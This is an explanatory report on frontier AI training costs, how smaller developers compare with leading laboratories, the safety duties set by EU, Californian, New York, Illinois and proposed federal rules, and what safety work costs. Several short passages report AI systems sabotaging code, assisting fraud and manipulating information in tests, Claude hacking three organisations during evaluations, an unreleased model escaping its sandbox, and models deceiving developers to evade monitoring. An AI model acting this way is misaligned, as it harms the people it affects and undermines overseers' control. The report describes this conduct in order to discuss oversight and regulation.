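# How smaller AI developers cope with frontier training costs and safety requirements

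## What does a frontier model cost, and who counts as a smaller developer?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when its developer releases it, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in March 2023. The leading laboratories now spend billions of dollars a year on computing alone. Smaller developers train general-purpose models with a small fraction of that money. They have to stay close enough to the frontier that people want their models, and also pay for the work that makes those models safe.

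A frontier model is a neural network, made up of a huge set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network can predict text well, and then until it is good at doing what users ask. The calculations run in parallel on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. Most of the chips are Nvidia GPUs, though Google designs its own, called TPUs. The processing power used to train, test and run models is called "compute". Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

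### What the money buys

The run that produces the released model is the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out where the money for such runs goes. On average the chips themselves took 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, and the cables and switches that join the servers into one cluster 17%. Energy averaged only 9%. (Finding enough power for a big cluster can still be a serious obstacle, but the electricity bill isn't what keeps smaller developers out.)

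Staff cost much more than electricity. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the team tried to count every cost from the first experiments to publication. R&D staff, including their pay in company shares, made up between 29% and 49% of the total. The number of named contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. The staff figures are uncertain because the team had to guess how much of each contributor's working time went into the model. The totals also leave out the cost of acquiring training data and of data-centre buildings, so the real costs were higher by some unknown amount.

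Two much smaller companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish audited accounts to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated from these accounts that R&D compute took about 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first three quarters of 2025, and staff about 15%. At Z.ai, the shares were about 59% and 23% in the first half of 2025. Both companies therefore spent about two and a half to three times as much on R&D compute as on their entire staff.

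### How to price a single run

When a developer owns its chips, Cottier and colleagues charge a training run only for the value the chips lose during the run, not for their whole purchase price, because the developer still has the chips afterwards. They call this the amortised cost.

The first step is to find what a chip is worth on the day that training starts. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, and the team sets the rate of loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, in line with the historical improvement in chips. If $P$ is the purchase price of a chip, with its share of the server and the network, and $t$ is the number of years since that chip became available, then the value at the start is

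$$V = \frac{P}{10^{\,0.14\,t}}$$

which leaves a one-year-old chip with about 72% of its price. The second step is to work out how much of $V$ disappears during the run:

$$\text{hardware cost} \approx V \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

Here chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they run, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the last factor is about 0.32, so using a chip for a year costs the project about a third of the chip's starting value. Energy is an additional cost, equal to the price of electricity times the power each chip draws, times an allowance for cooling and other overheads, times the chip-hours.

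Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips for $400 million, or $40,000 each with everything included. It starts training a year after the chips came on the market and trains for 90 days. Each chip is worth about $29,000 at the start and loses about $2,300 in value during the run, so the hardware cost is $23 million. With energy, the run costs roughly $25 million.

The much simpler alternative is to multiply the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a chip of the H100 generation. At $2 an hour, the same invented run, which used 21.6 million chip-hours, would cost $43 million.

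Cottier and colleagues found the same thing with real models, where the cloud method gave costs about twice as high on average. As they note in their summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a public rental price already includes energy and networking. It also has to cover the cloud company's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip. The biggest developers mostly avoid that price because they own their hardware or have private agreements with a supplier, so the team treats the cloud figure as an overestimate.

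That seems right for Google or OpenAI, but less so for a smaller developer. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax does all its R&D on rented cloud services. Z.ai appears to do most of its R&D that way too. Such companies may negotiate discounts, but they presumably pay closer to the upper figure, so the same run would cost the poorer developer more.

Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, including energy, and the cost of buying the hardware for it at $800 million. The amortised cost is the one to use for comparing models, but a newcomer that couldn't rent a cluster would have to raise something closer to the hardware cost. That cost has since grown, and a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre now takes $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

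### How fast the cost is growing

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues produced the amortised estimates of frontier training costs, and its best-known result is a growth rate. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. The amortised cost of the final training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 on, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud prices instead gave 2.5 times a year. The two methods give nearly the same growth rate even though their cost estimates for any one model differ by a factor of two, which is some reason to trust the growth rate more than the individual prices.

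The most commonly quoted projection starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and extends the growth rate of 2.4 times a year, which brings the most expensive training run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The team thought this might happen sooner, citing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate, with training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. It also estimates that the compute in frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. These rates are reasonably consistent, because AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Replacing 2.4 with 3.5 in the calculation from GPT-4 gives a cost of nearly $5 billion at the start of 2027, four or five times the earlier result. At either rate,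 the cost of a frontier run at least doubles every year.

### Why the price of one run misleads

When a developer or newspaper reports what a model cost to train, the figure usually covers only the final run. Before that run, the company has tested ideas at small scale, generated synthetic training data, and trained models it never released. R&D compute includes all of this work as well as the final runs. Anyone who wants to compete needs to know what share of R&D compute the final run uses.

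Denain and Wu estimated this for three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai they had the R&D compute bills from the stock-exchange documents, each covering a period of twelve months. They then listed the models that each company released in the year beginning one quarter later, since the spending comes before the release, and turned the training compute of each model into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

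Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed reached in practice, is low. They assumed 15% to 35% for the main part of training. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI for 2024.

Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI (out of about $5 billion), 12.3% at Z.ai (out of $216 million) and 22.6% at MiniMax (out of $141 million). These estimates are very uncertain. The plausible cost of Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's video models, ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP actually performed. Still, the share of spending was a quarter or less at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than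 twenty times as much as either of the others, so this looks like a real pattern.

These shares make the older estimates of development cost look low. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final training run, and so estimated the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million. Denain and Wu's shares imply a multiple of a bit over 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Denain and Wu count all of a company's R&D compute, including research that never led to a released model. But a competitor has to pay for that research too, or get its results some other way. By these multiples, a headline price of $30 million implies spending between $130 million and $310 million on R&D compute, plus salaries.

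A smaller developer behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for others and skip many of the experiments that failed. If that saves a lot, followers should use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. Z.ai doesn't fit this prediction. MiniMax does, but its fit depends heavily on that one uncertain video model. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems fair with three companies.

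### Who counts as a smaller developer

From here on, "smaller developer" means an organisation that trains or substantially modifies general-purpose models with about a tenth or less of a leading laboratory's compute budget. This threshold is arbitrary, but it falls in a gap between the companies whose spending is public.

Epoch AI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five laboratories that made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Dollar figures exist for only some of them, since Google and Meta divide their chips among their laboratories, their other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and would spend a projected $50 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's spending is on record because it has filed to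 go public, and the figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* for 2025 and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* for 2026.

| Developer | Period | What the figure counts | US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (as a non-profit) | 2017 | all computing | about 30 million | Quartz |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | R&D compute | 141 million | Denain and Wu |
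| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | R&D compute from outside suppliers | 216 million | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic | 2023 | all compute and infrastructure | 433 million | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2024 | R&D compute (estimate) | about 5 billion | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic | 2025 | all compute and infrastructure | 7.33 billion | Reuters |
| Anthropic | Jan to Sept 2026 | all compute and infrastructure | 18.8 billion | CNN Chile |
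| OpenAI | 2026 (projected) | all computing | 50 billion | Quartz |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, so only some can be compared. MiniMax spent about 3% as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, and Z.ai about 4%, though the periods overlap only partly. Both companies fall well within the definition of a smaller developer.

MiniMax (2026) reported R&D expenses of $297 million for the first half of 2026, up from $124 million a year earlier, and attributed the rise mainly to cloud services for training. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the same six months. MiniMax's budget was about a twentieth of that, and the ratio for compute alone is lower because MiniMax's figure includes salaries and Anthropic's doesn't.

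By then, MiniMax was spending more on R&D in a year than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. "Smaller" is relative, and the amount it refers to rises every year. A developer could spend $4 billion a year on compute and still count as smaller next to one with a $50 billion budget.

Spending by the smallest developers is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI spent $30 million in 2017, when it was a well-funded non-profit laboratory. Today's non-profits that train their own models, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, presumably spend much less than the leading companies, but exactly how much is a guess. Denain and Wu say that a shortage of reliable spending data stops them from covering more companies. Their best source so far is stock-market filings, which will never cover a non-profit.

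### What money has to do with safety

A developer also needs to be able to find and control dangerous behaviour in its own systems. In this report, "safety-critical capability" is a working term, not a standard one, for the staff, compute, models and tools needed to do this. A lack of money limits this capability in two ways.

Safety work costs money, because researchers draw salaries and their experiments run on the same chips as everything else. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the company can't use the hours it spends on testing for training or for customers. A fixed expense also takes a larger share of a smaller budget. A hypothetical $10 million testing programme would have taken 7% of MiniMax's R&D compute budget in the period above and 0.2% of OpenAI's. It is hard to tell from outside how much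 a leading laboratory spends on safety. Even Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*.

The other, less direct limit is that some safety research requires a capable model to study. Reuters mentions Anthropic research in which increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests. Sabotage like this takes some competence. A model that loses track of its task after three steps won't carry out a ten-step deception, so a researcher who has only that model can't observe one or check whether a proposed safeguard would catch it. If this is right, a developer that can't afford frontier training falls behind in some kinds of safety research as well as in capability.

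A developer with weaker models has weaker dangers to control, and at any given time it doesn't need to study behaviour that its systems can't produce. But smaller developers are trying to catch up, and one that succeeds will have a model capable of such behaviour before its staff have any experience of dealing with it. A stronger reason not to worry about lacking a capable model is that researchers can use other developers' models. They can download some strong models and rent access to others, though how far that makes up for not having their own depends on what they are allowed to see and change.

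## Which safety duties bind a smaller developer?

Some laws on advanced AI base a developer's safety duties on the size of its model, and others on its income. A smaller developer with a very large model and very little income may therefore have many safety duties in Europe and very few in California.

Legislators have used three measurements to decide whom a law covers: the compute used to build a model, the developer's revenue, and its development spending. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 relies mainly on compute. California, New York and Illinois use compute to identify the models, then revenue to identify the developers who owe the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add development spending. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according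 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A hypothetical developer with $80 million in annual revenue helps to compare these laws. It trains one model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP and later a larger one with 2×10²⁶. If it rents H100-generation chips at $2 per chip-hour and gets a quarter of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the final training run costs about $67 million for the smaller model and about $440 million for the larger one. The developer would need investors' money to pay for the larger run.

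### Compute, revenue and spending

A compute threshold does not depend on a developer's income, and the developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while all three states and the federal bill use 10²⁶ FLOP. The hypothetical developer's smaller model therefore uses three times the European threshold but less than a third of the American one.

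Under the American definitions, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definitions don't mention small-scale experiments, so a large part of a company's R&D compute isn't counted. The European Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data.

It is less clear what happens when a developer builds on a model that somebody else trained. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP and adds another 10²⁵ of its own. California's definition of a frontier model includes the original run. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and this company used a tenth of it. A lawyer could argue either way. (Europe has a separate rule for modified models.)

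A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027 but can't make them itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would protect small companies from the Act's duties if frontier training keeps getting bigger. However, only a new law could cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the thresholds.

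In the three states, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The hypothetical developer falls far below that threshold with either model. Revenue tends to come after a model is built, so a well-funded company can train a very large model before it has sold much.

California's law counts the revenue of a developer's "affiliates", meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. If a technology giant buys the hypothetical developer, the giant's revenue counts and the developer immediately becomes large. A minority investment without control wouldn't have this effect, but definitions of control vary. A draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball sets the threshold as low as 25% of the voting interests.

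Development spending reflects the scale of a developer's models more closely than revenue does, because training with 10²⁶ FLOP always requires substantial spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines development spending as money paid or incurred for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the accounts treat a payment as an expense or spread it over several years. This matters to a company that buys its chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's final run cost twenty times the run's amortised cost. The bill seems to count the full purchase cost, at least for the part of the hardware that the company uses for development. Ball's draft counts expenditure as recognised under standard accounting rules, which would presumably spread the purchase over the life of the chips.

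### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same designation, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. These rules apply to any company that puts its model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

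The developer of a model in this category has four safety duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office; and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure. It must also meet the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as providing technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Releasing a smaller model openly removes some of these ordinary duties, but a model with systemic risk keeps them all.

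All of these duties apply to the hypothetical developer because of its smaller model, and the larger model doesn't change them. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Act as adopted sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a leading laboratory, the 3% figure sets the maximum. For a company with $80 million in revenue, 3% would be only $2.4 million, so the maximum is €15 million, roughly a fifth of its annual revenue.

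The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns the four duties into detailed steps. Developers can show that they comply by signing it or by other means. Signatories write a safety and security framework explaining how they will identify risks and decide which are acceptable. Before release, they send the AI Office a report on the model. They also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a proper search finds nobody qualified. Initial incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

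The Code's easier terms for small companies mostly concern paperwork. A small signatory may put less detail in its model report where its size and capacity require this, and it can ask the AI Office for help, but it still has to do the risk assessment. The definition of "small" is fairly generous and includes what the EU calls small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover. The invented developer has too much revenue to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, for which the EU's turnover limit is €50 million, but it would probably qualify as a small mid-cap.

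### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's supported languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns danger, and a developer could provide them all without testing the model.

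Nearly all of the law's safety duties apply only to large developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an AI system committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The framework must cover risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and security for the parameters of unreleased models. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

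The invented developer's larger model brings a few other duties. The company must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must not punish employees who handle safety incidents for reporting serious dangers to the authorities, and they can sue if it does. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

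The incident rule covers the theft of a frontier model's parameters, or the loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that never looks for deception is unlikely to discover any. The duty to report incidents therefore probably achieves much less without a duty to assess risks.

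It is also unclear what penalty a smaller developer would face for ignoring these rules. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. So do the fines in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The invented developer therefore has duties in both states, but neither law sets a fine for it if it breaks them.

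New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and otherwise follows California's closely. The main difference for a smaller developer is a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Large developers must also register and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research, but it has no general exemption for non-profits, so an independent non-profit laboratory with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have the same duties as a company.

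Illinois went further, but its law also binds only large developers. Senate Bill 315 is the first law in the country to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in January 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Large developers have to register from January 2027, and the framework requirement starts in 2028.

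Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. The second description seems closer on who is covered, since the thresholds are the same in all three states. The invented developer would face different forms and deadlines but could probably use a single transparency report for all three.

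### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, divides developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP into three tiers. The tests for the upper two cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | transparency reports, incident reports |
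| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | published framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. The invented developer easily passes the revenue test for "large", since $80 million a year is well over $50 million in three years, so its tier depends on its spending. Its larger model's final run cost about $440 million. If that is between a tenth and a quarter of its R&D compute spending, as Denain and Wu found for three companies, the total comes to roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. On newer chips the run might cost only a third as much, and a company that copied other people's methods could skip many experiments, so its total might stay below $1 billion. Still, a smaller developer with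 a model this size would be close to the $1 billion threshold.

The bill would therefore put the heavier duties on some developers that all three states exempt. A company that spent on R&D at MiniMax's rate in the first half of 2026 would exceed $1 billion in about 20 months, though it would also need a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to be covered. Because a developer must pass both tests, a company that spent $5 billion of investors' money on a model and sold nothing would, oddly, stay in the lowest tier.

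A large developer would have to publish a framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the framework, but not whether the framework was good enough. The licensed bodies that assess very large developers would make that judgement, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

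Even the lowest tier would face stricter rules than it does under state law. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters would count as an incident even if no one was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours. Any frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, so a transparency report published 30 days late could in principle cost $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer, whatever its income, to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

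The same summary says the bill is meant to replace closely related state laws, and names those in California, New York and Illinois. A smaller developer would get one set of rules in exchange for potentially stricter ones.

None of this is law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. In mid-September its lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte also said Congress could combine it with other AI bills in time for a December floor vote. Even if that happened, the first frameworks and audits would not be due until a year after enactment, in late 2027.

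### The two models compared

The table shows what the hypothetical developer would have to do under each law. The European column assumes that the developer follows the Code of Practice. The FRONTIER Act columns show what would apply if Congress passed the bill as introduced.

| Duty | EU, either model | All US laws, 3×10²⁵ FLOP | Three states, 2×10²⁶ FLOP | FRONTIER Act, 2×10²⁶ FLOP, under $1 billion spent | FRONTIER Act, 2×10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion or more spent |
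|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, for the regulator | No | No | No | Yes, published |
| Assessment of severe risks | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Yes, including risks | No | Yes, basic facts | Yes, basic facts | Yes, including risks |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security for the model | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No | No | No | Annual audit |

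For a developer that sells in Europe, the duties in the European column largely answer the question, because it has to meet them anyway. A developer that stays out of the EU could train a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, about six times the compute of its earlier one, and no American law now in force would require it to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Should small developers be exempt?

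The usual argument for exemptions is that applying the full duties to everyone above a compute line would reduce competition. Writing a framework and hiring an auditor are largely fixed costs, so they take up a larger share of a small budget. Some developers would give up on large models, leaving the market to a few very rich laboratories. The California legislature gave this reason in SB 53, saying that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Obernolte made a similar point about the federal bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, describing its focus as "the largest developers and most advanced models".

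If a small company's model is well behind the best ones, it may also add little danger. Other models could already do whatever it can do, and governments and security teams have had some time to prepare.

The opposing argument is based on what the model can do. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, the number of people at risk doesn't depend on the developer's sales. These laws define catastrophic risk entirely by what happens in the world, with no revenue figure. They also partly reject the idea that a follower's model adds no risk. They exclude dangerous information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same help.

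California's legislature also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether low revenue means being behind the frontier. The safety argument for exemptions applies only to developers that are behind, which a revenue test doesn't measure. A company with $80 million in sales might be two years behind the leaders or level with them. The cost of frontier training currently makes the second case unlikely, but a single large investment can change that.

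*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request before the legislature passed SB 53, advised against general thresholds based on traits of the developer, such as its size. Company size is easy to check, but a small company can build a powerful model and a huge company may do very little with AI. Among the cost-based measures, the experts preferred training compute, and they advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. They also saw promise in thresholds based on a model's tested risks or its effects after release, though these are harder to apply because someone has to do the testing first. SB 53 does combine measures, but it pairs compute with the developer's revenue, which is the kind of threshold the experts doubted most.

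Different duties can have different thresholds. Exempting a small developer from annual audits or quarterly filings is fairly easy to defend, since those mostly check how a company is run, and a company of 80 people has less to check. Excusing a developer from testing a very large model for dangerous abilities before release is much harder to justify. Europe's Code comes close to this split, letting small companies write shorter reports but still requiring them to assess the risks.

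Exemptions also end abruptly. In Illinois, from 2028, a developer that passes $500 million in revenue has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. After its first year, the FRONTIER Act would also give newly large developers 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. A company that had put off all its safety work until then would have to find staff, write procedures and test its models in three months, probably while growing quickly.

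## What does safety work cost, and how much of it is the same for every developer?

Some of the costs of building up safety work from nothing are about the same for every developer, and these fixed costs hurt smaller developers most. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen needs biologists to write the questions and judge the answers, and their fees don't depend much on whether the model cost $5 million or $500 million to train. Other costs grow with the size of the model, the number of users, or the number of AI agents that the developer runs.

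### The parts of the bill

The table divides safety work into eight parts. The split is approximate, because almost every part has some fixed and some growing costs.

| Work | Roughly fixed | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations: testing whether a model can help with, say, a weapon or a cyberattack | Specialists, writing the tests | Model size, number of models |
| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find ways around its safeguards | A skilled team and its tools | Number of models and products |
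| Alignment training: training a model to behave as its developer intends | Research into methods | Model size |
| Protecting the model's weights (its parameters) from theft | Security staff, access controls | Number of machines, and what the weights are worth to a thief |
| Monitoring of use | Designing the monitor | Requests and agent actions |
| Incident response | Staff on call, good records | Number of incidents, and the records to search |
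| Legal compliance | Frameworks, reports, audits | Number of releases and of places with their own rules |
| Delay | Very little | Sales and lead lost each week |

Evaluations have a growing part, but it grows more slowly than the cost of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running the model takes about two. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the training text, training compute rises fourfold, but a fixed set of tests takes only twice as much compute to run. Tests should therefore use a smaller share of the budget as models get bigger, unless the developer also has to make them longer. (It often does. Testing whether an agent can carry out a two-day cyberattack takes far more tokens than a multiple-choice exam.)

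Monitoring costs depend mostly on traffic. Many developers use a safeguard classifier, a second and usually smaller model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A classifier with a tenth of the main model's parameters adds very roughly a tenth to the cost of serving customers if it reads everything once. The developer can spend much less by running a very cheap check on everything and sending only suspicious cases to the larger classifier. If the cheap check adds 1% and passes on one case in fifty, the total comes to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a classifier's design can affect the cost more than the company's size does.

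Anthropic monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

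The computing cost of all this must rise with the number of agents, but the labor cost barely does. A developer with a hundredth as many agents would still need the same software and someone qualified to review the worst cases.

Security and incident response can take much more work than a company expects. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. After AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in summer 2026, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If a company had run only 1,000 evaluations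 and kept the records, it would have had far less to review.

### What the large laboratories disclose

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, gives the clearest figure for safety's share of computing. In the week from July 13 to 20, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the R&D that AI itself drove.

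Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. The estimates also cover only one week, and Anthropic's staff had to label the work as best they could.

If the July week was typical, the six per cent of Anthropic's research compute came to about $350 million in the first half of 2026, based on the Tom's Hardware estimate of the company's compute spending. That is two and a half times what MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

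In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Because the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, it doesn't grow with the company's compute. If that compute grows tenfold, the pledged amount is only 2% of the new total.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Even a small shift of resources at OpenAI would exceed a smaller developer's whole operation. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, so 1% of it is 17,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would pay for about 8,000 chips for a year.

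Staff are easier to count than compute. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and that in November 2026 it was moving more than 100 others. At $500,000 a year each, which is a guess and may well be low for senior engineers in San Francisco, those 100 would cost $50 million a year. MiniMax's entire staff cost about that much in 2025, based on Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts.

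### An illustrative safety budget

Suppose that safety work costs any developer $20 million a year, plus 5% of what it spends on compute. Both numbers are invented, though the second is close to Anthropic's 6%. If $C$ is compute spending in millions of dollars, safety costs this share of it:

$$\text{safety share} = 0.05 + \frac{20}{C}$$

| Compute spending | Safety cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $25 million | 25% |
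| $141 million (as at MiniMax) | $27 million | 19% |
| $216 million (as at Z.ai) | $31 million | 14% |
| $400 million | $40 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $70 million | 7% |
| $7 billion | $370 million | 5.3% |

(The table shows what the formula implies, and MiniMax and Z.ai may really spend much more or less than this on safety.)

The burden falls quickly at first as spending rises. A developer spending $1 billion pays only two percentage points more than the 5% minimum. If the formula is roughly right, fixed safety costs are a serious problem for companies with $100 million or $200 million and a minor one for companies with $1 billion.

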